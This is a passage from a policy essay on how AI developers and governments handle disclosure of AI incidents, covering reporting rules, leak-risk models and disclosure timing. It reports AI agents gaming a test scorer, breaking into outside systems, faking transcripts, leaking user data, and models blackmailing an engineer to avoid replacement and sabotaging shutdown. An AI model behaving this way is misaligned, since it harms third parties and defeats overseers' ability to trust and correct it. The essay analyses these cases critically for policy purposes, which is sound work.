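A developer might conclude that volunteering information only brings more questions. In this case it probably did OpenAI little harm, since the Commission would have read about the break-in within a day anyway. A developer whose incident nobody else has noticed has more reason to hesitate. The Commission also has limited means of checking what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and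 they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

### Washington demands immediate disclosure

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so they would be due on 1 February 2027 if the count began that day. By 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about its model's visa applications, the task force had announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm.

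The legal force of this demand is unclear. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or way of monitoring compliance. A few days earlier, Clayton's office had described a preference for voluntary standards over mandatory federal restrictions (Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*). On 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*), so reporting is presumably not compulsory yet.

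The task force's membership may also make developers cautious. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, five days after news of the disclosure demand. There is no evidence that anything a developer told the task force led to the subpoenas. But the American aviation system has pilots send reports to NASA because NASA can't punish anyone, whereas one of the task force's leaders runs an enforcement agency.

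At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer notes that three agencies published their own guidance the next day, 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, of which the last three deal with reporting:

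- **Practice 8, "Coordinate with Affected Parties".** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. They should also share lessons with the companies that supplied the test or the infrastructure.
- **Practice 9, "Notify Government".** Developers should first make any reports that the law requires, including to CISA and law enforcement. They should then voluntarily tell NIST's and the NSA's AI centres about control incidents and near misses.
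- **Practice 10, "Share Information Publicly".** The Vanguard USA describes this as sharing details where appropriate and as early as feasible. National Law Review reads it more narrowly, as publication when and where it is required.

Practice 9 fills part of the gap in the state laws because it covers near misses and applies whether or not anyone was hurt, but developers aren't legally required to follow it.

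TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance addresses developers and leaves victims without instructions. He says four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, but by his own tally the number is most likely over 80. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The criticism is partly fair, though Practice 8 would help victims if developers followed it properly. The Australian Medicare case shows how developers can fail to do so. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. A government that wants early, confidential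 notice should at least publish an address for it and have someone on duty to read the messages.

Little had been settled by the end of November. On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA, but the government announced no final rule. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and how to share them. The 2015 law that helps companies and the government exchange cybersecurity information was due to expire in December.

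A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that a two-thirds majority might support compulsory incident reporting to Congress, enough to override a presidential veto. But reports to Congress would be hard to keep confidential, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A senator could read a confidential report aloud on the Senate floor, and the developer could not sue.

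### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, written by Zaheed Kara, asks governments to:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer;
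5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The first two changes might have helped with the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the cybersecurity test. A law requiring OpenAI to report the alert within California's 15 days would have set a deadline of 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, more than a week before the break-in began. An official would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to act on it, but a duty to report would at least have made someone at OpenAI responsible for deciding what the alert meant.

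The drawback would be many reports of little interest, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. To limit this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later, and could combine and anonymise less urgent events in periodic reports. A near miss of a familiar kind might need only one line in a quarterly table.

Independent investigation would solve the EU's problem of relying on developers' own declarations. It would also give another organisation access to raw evidence, so the law would have to specify what the investigator may publish and what it must give the agency. The proposed federal investigation boards would face the same questions.

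The fourth recommendation would let victims decide when to name the developer. Hugging Face published its first account without knowing whose agents had attacked it. If victims could identify the developer from their own logs, they could call the right company at once and name it publicly on the first day. That would help victims, but developers would have a reason to resist the idea because they would lose the time they now have to investigate before anyone connects them to the incident.

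Safe harbours are worth trying, but a trial in one state would offer less protection than the term suggests. California's attorney general could promise not to seek penalties over a voluntary report, but that promise wouldn't bind the FTC, the eight states that have sued OpenAI, or a company whose server an agent had damaged. So developers might report little during the trial even if a national safe harbour would work well.

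A trial could still measure how much immunity adds to the effect of confidentiality, which the Danish aviation experience did not show. A government could start with confidential reporting, add the safe harbour a year later without changing anything else, and compare each year's reports with the incidents that came to light in other ways.

### Reports that nobody uses

A confidential report can fail to prevent the next incident because nobody with the power to act reads it. Arnold and Llerena describe information sharing as a matter of return on investment, since most of the work is done once a developer has written the report. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict what officials may share from developers' assessments of their internal use of AI. A warning about a model that deceives its developer is much less useful if the Illinois state agency that receives it does not share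 it.

The federal government is not obviously a better place for confidential reports. Practice 9 directs voluntary reports to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the AI centre at NIST. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing "tens of thousands" of cases in September. If CAISSI received 20,000 reports in a year, a low reading of that figure, its entire budget would come to $500 per report.

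From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, because it fell below the threshold.

An agency that receives a report in confidence also loses free help from outsiders. Arnold and Llerena observe that some of the best questions about the break-in came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. If an agency had received the same facts in confidence, it would have had to think of those questions itself.

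Even so, an agency can combine reports from people who don't know about one another, which outsiders can't do. SC Media's *One report, many missions* gives the example of a cyberattack in which one company notices odd logins, another finds malicious software and a third suffers an outage. Anthropic's incidents left similarly scattered traces, which nobody connected to an AI test until Anthropic searched its own records.

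The EU's experience suggests that reports are more likely to be useful when the recipient can demand answers. The Commission judged the first accounts insufficient and asked for more. California's office could hardly do the same about an incident outside its law. The Commission had not published any findings by late November, so it is too early to say whether its questions made anyone safer.

An agency could show that it uses reports without revealing what they contain. Every quarter it could publish how many reports it received, how quickly it replied, how many follow-up questions it asked and how many warnings it sent to other developers. Congress could then ask, for example, why an agency that received 40 reports sent no warnings.

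### More recipients, more leaks

The remedy for unused reports is to share them more widely, which makes leaks more likely. The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients, even if each is careful. Suppose each organisation holding a report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If *n* organisations hold it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one organisation, 18% for ten and 45% for thirty. The 2% is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, since everyone who has a report about a famous company is tempted to leak it.

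Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a report of a serious enough incident might reach ten recipients. The developer might report to eight bodies: three states, the EU's AI Office, a national authority in Europe, CISA, and the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. California could then send its copy to the governor and the legislature.

In one case, a State Department official has already described what Anthropic told the department, and UA.News attributes the number and dates of the visa applications to that official. Anthropic also published its own account, so the disclosure probably did the company little harm. It would have mattered more if Anthropic had still been looking for the cause, or if its notice to the department had explained how to repeat the behaviour.

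The damage from a leak depends on what the report contains. A state report with a date and a short description could go to many people without much risk. Very few people should see an analysis of the cause that includes transcripts and details of an unrepaired flaw. A government could send a short notice to every agency that might need it, and let officials who need the full file read it at the agency that holds it. Other countries could also receive the notice first. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) already allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed a suitable agreement.

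Filing fewer reports would also reduce leaks. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own rule, if the federal one is at least as strict. Michael's process could eventually replace several filings with one. But California might then no longer receive its own copy, and would depend on a federal government whose AI centre has stopped publishing its research.

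Developers also worry that agencies will receive a report legitimately and then use it against them. The SC Media article argues that when CISA passes on a company's report of a cyberattack, the legal protections should still apply, and the company should not face extra liability because of how the government shares the information. Congress has already provided much of this in a 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure. Reports under that law are exempt from public records requests, don't waive privilege, and can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they got only from the report. CISA has not yet issued the final rule that would put the reporting duty into effect.

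That law was written for victims, but an AI developer whose own agent is the attacker is in a different position. Giving the developer the same protection would be too generous if its report were the only way for a regulator to learn that it had ignored a warning. A narrower rule could protect the developer's explanation of the cause but let regulators use the basic facts, including when the first alert came and who received it.

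## Why developers disclose before an investigation is finished

A developer that expects a confidential report to leak has a reason to publish first. It may also want to warn others, or to describe the incident before a critic does. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after making the connection and five weeks before publishing its technical report, and any of these motives may have played a part. A company that publishes within a day has had little time to check what it says.

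### Early, leaked, staged or premature

Premature disclosure means releasing an incident's facts or causes before the review has checked them or before the review's rules allow it. Boeing's press briefing about the door plug was premature in both ways, because the company speculated about causes and broke its agreement with the accident board.

An early warning can help people protect themselves without saying what caused the incident. In the invented case, the developer can tell the accounting firm on the first day that an agent logged in to the firm's server with a default password, because the logs show it. It would be premature to add that the engineer who set up the filter had been careless, because nobody has interviewed her yet.

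A leak is an unauthorized release, and it can be accurate. If an engineer gives a reporter the final report a week early, she breaks the inquiry's rules, but investigators have already checked the facts. An authorized announcement can still mislead the public, for example when the chief executive names a cause that nobody has checked.

In a staged release, the first notice can be very incomplete without being premature, as long as investigators have checked what it contains. A developer can also publish before it has fixed the problem, because it can establish what a model did long before it knows how to stop it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI originally collected several cases of misaligned behaviour before publishing them, but decided in September 2026 to release reports quickly, even when it had not fully corrected the behaviour. A developer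 should still withhold details that would help someone exploit the weakness.

In its first post about Hugging Face, OpenAI called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened. It promised a fuller report "in the coming weeks" but set no dates, so the plan was looser than a staged release. It also explained why the agents had attacked, though defenders didn't urgently need to know this and investigators later described the reasons differently.

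### How long can 300 people keep a secret?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the risk of exposure can push a developer to publish.

Suppose that *N* people know about an incident and that each leaks it at a constant rate of *h* per month. Outsiders discover it at a rate of *v* per month, for example by finding traces in their own logs. If all these events are independent, the chance that the incident stays private for *t* months is

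exp(−(*Nh* + *v*)*t*)

and the chance of exposure is one minus that. Set *h* at 0.001, which makes everyone very discreet, since one person alone would take about 83 years on average to leak. Over two months, 30 such people have a 6% chance of exposure if no outsider can find the evidence. For 300 people the chance is 45%. If only 30 people know but outsiders discover the incident at a rate of 0.3 per month, it is about 48%.

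The developer then has to compare costs. Disclosing early costs *D*, which includes bad headlines and the embarrassment of correcting mistakes. Waiting costs *W* if nobody finds out in the meantime and *E* if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is *p*, waiting costs *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Disclosing early is cheaper when

*p* > (*D* − *W*) / (*E* − *W*)

With *D* = 4, *W* = 2 and *E* = 10, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%.

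| Who could expose it | Chance of exposure in two months | Average cost of waiting (disclosing early costs 4) | Time until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 insiders | 6% | 2.5 | 9.6 months |
| 300 insiders | 45% | 5.6 | 1.0 month |
| 30 insiders, and outsiders with evidence | 48% | 5.9 | 0.9 months |

The developer in the first row should wait, and the other two should publish. They would pass the threshold after about a month, whereas OpenAI took 37 days from linking its agents with the break-in to publishing its technical report. With these numbers, a developer would publish before an investigation of that length had finished, even though everyone working on it was very discreet.

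A thorough investigation also makes exposure more likely, because it involves more people. OpenAI describes a company-wide response that included outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts. It also had to deal with Hugging Face, with the maker of the software its agents had exploited and, later, with METR and Redwood.

Outsiders may discover incidents more easily than developers expect. In what OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident", its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They published on a Friday, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

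Insiders are probably also more willing to leak a secret when they think it is dangerous. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) mentions three safety researchers who reportedly left the company after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. Altman declined to comment on them. Telling an evaluator increases the number of people who know, though it is not the same as telling the press.

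The model leaves out a lot. It treats leaks as independent, although a reporter who hears a rumour will call several people, and one of them may confirm what none would have volunteered. It also includes only silence and publication as options, although a developer can disclose some facts and hold back others. Most importantly, it counts only the developer's costs. The accounting firm needs to change its password in all three rows of the table, including the one in which the developer does best to say nothing.

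### When a rival's bad news comes first

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta all disclosed incidents. Economists have studied similar runs of bad news among listed companies. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, offer a model in which investors don't know whether a firm has any news to report. It works roughly as follows:

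1. A firm with bad news keeps quiet. Investors can't distinguish it from a firm that has learned nothing, so its share price stays higher than it would if they knew.
2. The firm expects public news about its industry. It can't take back a disclosure, so it has a reason to wait and see whether the public news lifts its price by more than its own announcement would. Acharya compares this to holding an option and says that firms may go completely silent in the period before the public news arrives.
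3. If the public news is bad, investors think worse of every silent firm. One whose own news is only moderately bad can then raise its price by revealing it. Good public news has the opposite effect and makes firms wait longer.

Suppose investors value an AI developer at 100 if it stays silent and at 80 if it admits a minor break-in, so it stays silent. Then a rival admits a break-in, and investors mark silent developers down to 65 because they suspect those developers have had break-ins too. In this more pessimistic market, a developer that admits a minor break-in is worth 75, so it now gains by disclosing. A developer whose value would fall to 40 if it admitted a much worse incident still stays silent. If companies behave this way, a series of disclosures will leave out the worst incidents.

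The events of 2026 superficially fit this pattern, since bad news came in a cluster and the first disclosure preceded the others by days. But in the 2009 version of the paper, Acharya and colleagues assume that a firm learns its own news at a random time unrelated to the state of the economy. Anthropic learned about its three incidents because it read OpenAI's post and searched its own test records. The post may not have given Anthropic any new motive to disclose. Honest companies that published whatever they found within a week would have disclosed on much the same dates.

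The model also concerns managers whose pay depends on a market price. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer, although both had investors to consider. Meta and Google's parent did, so the theory should apply better to them. Meta disclosed on 5 August, but Google confirmed its breaches only in September, after the press had reported them. Google may not have known about them earlier, or its news may have been bad enough to hide. The theory is consistent with either explanation, so it is hard to test on one company.

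There are other explanations for the timing. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, in the middle of the run. The second company to disclose an incident may also get less attention than the first. If that reduced the harm of early disclosure from 4 to 3 in the earlier illustration, the threshold would fall from 25% to 12.5%.

Comparing the date a developer learned of an incident with the date it published would help show whether it chose the timing strategically or had only just discovered the incident. The timing of the six cases that OpenAI released on 16 September looks more strategic. According to Financial Express, OpenAI had discovered at least three of them on 25 May, 114 days earlier. It published them 12 days after the researchers' report on the wiki. In between, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past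 time" to define when and how it would share such incidents. OpenAI appears to have been responding to outside pressure, though that pressure came from the exposure of its own agents and not from a rival's disclosure.

### Stealing thunder

Trial lawyers often tell a jury about their own client's weaknesses before the other side can, a tactic called "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). They gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal trial. In one, nobody mentioned a damaging fact about the defendant; in another, the prosecutor revealed it; and in the third, the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor did. A second experiment, with 148 students, used a civil case and a damaging fact about a key witness. In both experiments, the fact did significantly less harm when the side it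 hurt brought it up first, apparently because the students found that side more credible.

"Significantly" here means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation; the effect could be large or small. If the first experiment divided its students evenly, each version had about 86. An experiment with groups of that size will usually detect a modest difference of 0.4 standard deviations but will often miss anything smaller. Significant results from experiments of this size also tend to overstate the true effect. A developer also can't convert a mock juror's rating into customers kept or lawsuits avoided.

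In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen extended the idea from courtrooms to companies. People rated an organisation as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. For *Stormy Weather* (2003), Arpan and Pompper ran an experiment with people working or training as journalists. Self-disclosure made the company's spokesperson more credible to them, but it also made them more interested in the story.

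The benefit of disclosing first can disappear if the audience recognises it as a tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that stealing thunder, or revealing damaging information about your own side before an opponent does, stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to mock jurors. AI developers have many critics who will point it out to the public.

These experiments compare confessing with being exposed, but not with keeping a secret that nobody ever discovers, so they don't show whether a developer should reveal an incident that has left no trace outside the company. The damaging facts in the experiments are also fixed and correct, so the experiments don't test the main risk of premature disclosure, which is having to change the story later.

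In July, OpenAI could not be the first to disclose the break-in, because Hugging Face had already announced it, but OpenAI could still be the first to reveal whose agents were responsible.

### Credit, customers and public offerings

Disclosing first also lets a developer choose how an incident is presented. On 21 July, OpenAI announced in a post that it was partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident. The post included friendly comments from Hugging Face's chief executive and invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's cyber models. A reporter who had uncovered the incident would have presented it differently.

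A developer can also use disclosure to criticise competitors. According to Constantin, Altman argued in October that many firms would not report a model that had logged in with a password posted on the web, or used a well-known flaw that most sites had already fixed. If that is true, OpenAI's list of incidents is longer partly because it is more honest. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know what other firms have left out.

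A developer may hope that its openness will force rivals to follow. After Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. Apollo will send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR and Redwood accepted in July, so competition did bring some improvement.

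Disclosure also helps competitors. To explain the break-in, OpenAI had to reveal that it had trained a research model for persistence and collaboration among agents. It also revealed that another unreleased model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to the same internal software. Other developers could learn about OpenAI's research plans from this, as well as about the failure. Companies that volunteer information also attract scrutiny their quieter rivals avoid, as Arnold and Llerena warned.

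Anthropic had faced this problem a year earlier, in May 2025, when it published a 120-page safety report on its Claude Opus 4 model. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, the model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, describes the backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. An Anthropic product manager had told Goldman before the launch that the company wanted a "race to the top" in safety. Goldman worried that other developers would instead learn to disclose less.

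Her examples don't establish that they did. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April, and Google had published a thin one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March. Both happened before the backlash, so it can't have caused them. Anthropic itself kept publishing. Its 2026 report on Opus 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable, said that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in tests that it could not complete without escaping.

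Saying less did not protect OpenAI for long in 2025 either. Within days of Anthropic's report, the outside group Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. Palisade could run its own tests on o3, but outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

A planned sale of shares to the public changes these calculations. Financial Express presents OpenAI's new openness in September as preparation for its delayed public offering. The newspaper's interpretation makes sense, because shareholders can sue over important omissions, which gives a company reason to disclose bad news before the sale. In the illustration, if exposure after the offering would cost 20 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 25% to 11%. With 30 discreet insiders, the chance of exposure would then reach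 the threshold after about four months instead of nearly ten.

An offering can also discourage early disclosure. A company about to set its share price will be tempted to keep an incident out of the news for a few more weeks, particularly if its managers think the incident is too small for the law to require disclosure. Given both pressures, companies will probably disclose early the incidents they expect investors to discover and delay disclosing the rest.

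### What OpenAI's first account got wrong

On 26 August, OpenAI, and METR and Redwood separately, published much fuller accounts of the break-in. Several details had changed since July.

| | OpenAI on 21 July | Findings of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" | About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on Sol |
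| Apparent motive | To obtain the test's solutions | METR and Redwood: mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI: looking up solutions was a primary driver |
| Tampering with records | Not mentioned | Agents faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined |
| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | Late May, 27 June and 5 July |

Most of these differences are omissions. OpenAI could hardly have counted the agents in a day, and leaving out the number was better than guessing. It corrected the word "pre-release" in an update on 28 July, a week later. The missing warnings are more troubling, because at least some people at OpenAI already knew about them. Arnold and Llerena asked in July whether the company had seen similar incidents before, and did not get an answer until August.

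OpenAI's account of its agents' motive is the clearest case of a premature conclusion. One day after connecting the agents with the break-in, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested they were fixated on finding a solution to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the "flag", a code that shows a task has been solved. The agents had read a research paper about the test and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for other runs of the test to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

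OpenAI's account of 26 August largely agrees on the facts and differs mainly in emphasis. It says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. They were mistaken, since OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got the flag, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

The distinction matters for prevention. If agents attack other companies to steal answers, a developer can keep the answers off the internet, but that would not have helped much here. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A better remedy is to train models to report that a task seems impossible and then stop, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

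Later accounts can also be wrong. Common Dreams, describing the August findings, wrote that the agents had tried to hide their behaviour from the company's human workers. But METR and Redwood had found that whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators also revised their report substantially as OpenAI gave them more data. Their first set of transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it could easily have misrepresented how the agents spent their time.

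Early reassurance can be as unreliable as an early explanation. On 28 July, OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. Two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that, two months after its first post, OpenAI was still trying to understand the full scope of what its agents had done (*OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, 2026). By then it had also disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

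Still, the public was better off because of the 21 July post. Anthropic began its review two days later and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. If OpenAI had waited until 26 August and Anthropic had reacted just as quickly, those organisations would have heard around the beginning of September. But Anthropic only needed to know that agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached a real company, so OpenAI could have published that and left the motive for later.

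### Altman's reason for going more slowly

By late September, critics were accusing OpenAI of disclosing too little and too late. Altman admitted on X that the company had been slower than it would have liked. He said it was trying to balance transparency against "gaining a clear understanding from petabytes of agent activity logs" and working with the affected organisations, according to Asianet Newsable.

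The first part of this is believable. METR and Redwood needed six days to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, and a petabyte of logs would hold far more. But the volume of logs is a better reason to delay an explanation than to delay a notice. OpenAI didn't need to read petabytes of logs to tell the Australian government that an agent had taken files from its Medicare portal.

OpenAI also moved much faster when someone else had already published. It took one day to announce its role at Hugging Face, but nearly four months to publish the cases it had discovered on 25 May, which were much less likely to come out. The volume of logs doesn't explain that difference very well, since some of those cases were simple. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file in an answer about lakes.

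The second part of Altman's reason is that other organisations are involved. In October he told Politico that OpenAI was in the process of disclosing more incidents, none as serious as those already public. Constantin reports that some involve security flaws, so OpenAI gives the affected groups time to fix the flaws and often lets them decide when to go public. This is considerate and avoids publicising a flaw before it is fixed. But an organisation that left a well-known flaw open for years may prefer that nobody hears about it. The developer would have no reason to object, and other organisations with the same flaw would not be warned.

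## When confidentiality should give way

If a developer and an organisation that its AI agent broke into both prefer silence, neither has a reason to warn anyone else. A confidentiality rule therefore needs exceptions that apply whether or not they agree. There are good grounds for disclosure during an inquiry when someone affected needs to protect themselves, the danger continues, the investigator may be concealing wrongdoing, or the public has to decide on a policy before the inquiry ends. None of these grounds requires the developer to release everything in the investigation file.

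### People who need to protect themselves

The argument for warning an affected person or organisation has four premises:

1. The developer knows what its AI system did to them, and they don't.
2. They could reduce the harm if they knew, for instance by changing a password.
3. The warning is less useful the later it arrives.
4. The developer can give it without revealing what witnesses said or guessing at the cause.

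A developer is most likely to dispute the last premise. Early findings can be wrong, and a mistaken warning might lead a hospital to shut down a system that it needs. The developer should therefore say how sure it is, but it should still warn the hospital, which can better judge what harm a shutdown would do. The notice needs to cover only what the system did and when, which accounts and files it touched, what remains uncertain and whom to call.

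Two incidents from 2026 show how much a duty to warn would achieve. The dates for the Australian Medicare portal come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and those for the false murder tip from The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. (PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) dates the tip to 28 July, but other reports agree on 18 July.)

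| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer discovers it | August | 28 September |
| Developer gives notice | 10 September | 7 October |
| Delay in detection | 44 to 74 days | 72 days |
| Delay in notice | 10 to 40 days | 9 days |

In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Requiring notice within three days of discovery would have saved between 7 and 37 days in Australia and six in Philadelphia. Only better monitoring could have shortened the rest of the delay. Detection accounted for nearly all of the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" that the Philadelphia police called unacceptable.

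The Australian agency had more use for an early warning. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model ran commands on the government system, viewed internal files and login credentials, and saved files there. The agency needed to replace those credentials and inspect those files regardless of what caused the breach.

Earlier notice would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because the tip was in a spam folder. But the police found it there only after Anthropic told them about it. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those nine days on an invented lead. The duty to warn should therefore depend on what harm is possible at the time the developer discovers the incident, because the developer often can't tell whether the recipient has avoided that harm by chance.

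### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on AI. He apologised for the breach and said that OpenAI's response to it was "not good enough". He explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). When a member asked why OpenAI had not called ministers, Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

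OpenAI's notice went to a general inbox that staff check only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). That would add about a day to a delay of at least ten days, and waiting for more facts probably added much more. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, so the first premise of the argument for a warning held.

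Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now gives notice even when it doesn't fully understand an incident. It also monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. The evidence is limited to one case reported by the company itself, but the two changes at least address both kinds of delay.

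Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". By then, Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days and had not yet told the police. Nine days may still count as "a matter of days", so a notice rule needs to set a specific time limit.

Kwon and Orr gave their evidence in public, and the press accounts of the hearing mention no private session. Australian committees can hold one. In a 2018 transcript reproduced in the blog post *Quote Of The Year* (2018), a Senate committee chair explained that witnesses may ask to speak in private and that anyone who threatens or disadvantages them over their evidence may be in contempt. In February 2026, an Australian state inquiry into illegal tobacco heard three witnesses from Philip Morris in private and then published the transcript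 without their names, according to The Medical Republic's *Secret Big Tobacco hearings will be released eventually… redacted*.

Anonymity would suit an engineer better than an executive. A committee could learn from the engineer how the model got past its restrictions, while the company still had to answer publicly for its conduct. The tobacco case also shows that anonymity can cause resentment. At a separate Senate inquiry that also kept Philip Morris witnesses anonymous, the head of a lung charity asked why his own staff had to show their names and faces to organised crime gangs.

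### When the danger continues

A developer can call the victims it knows about, but to reach people it hasn't identified, it may have to warn the public. This applies if the danger is likely to continue during the inquiry, outsiders can do something about it, and the developer can't remove it sooner by itself. Often the developer can remove the danger sooner. When an agent misbehaves only inside a test, for example, the developer can stop the test, and a public warning adds little.

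The July break-in is a harder case because OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI could stop its agents, but others could still find the flaw. Warning every customer of that software would also have told attackers where to look, and some customers take weeks to install a fix.

Who should be told about a software flaw before it is repaired depends largely on whether customers can protect themselves. If they can switch off the faulty feature, the AI developer or the software's maker should tell them to do so at once, and needn't explain how the attack works. If they can't, and nobody else seems to be using the flaw, the developer should tell the maker and a government cybersecurity agency and wait for the repair. Security researchers commonly give a maker about 90 days before they publish. That seems long for a flaw that an AI agent found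 by itself, because another developer's agent could find it too.

A warning must also be specific enough to act on. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents, which may be good advice but doesn't specify which setting to change.

### When the investigator may be hiding something

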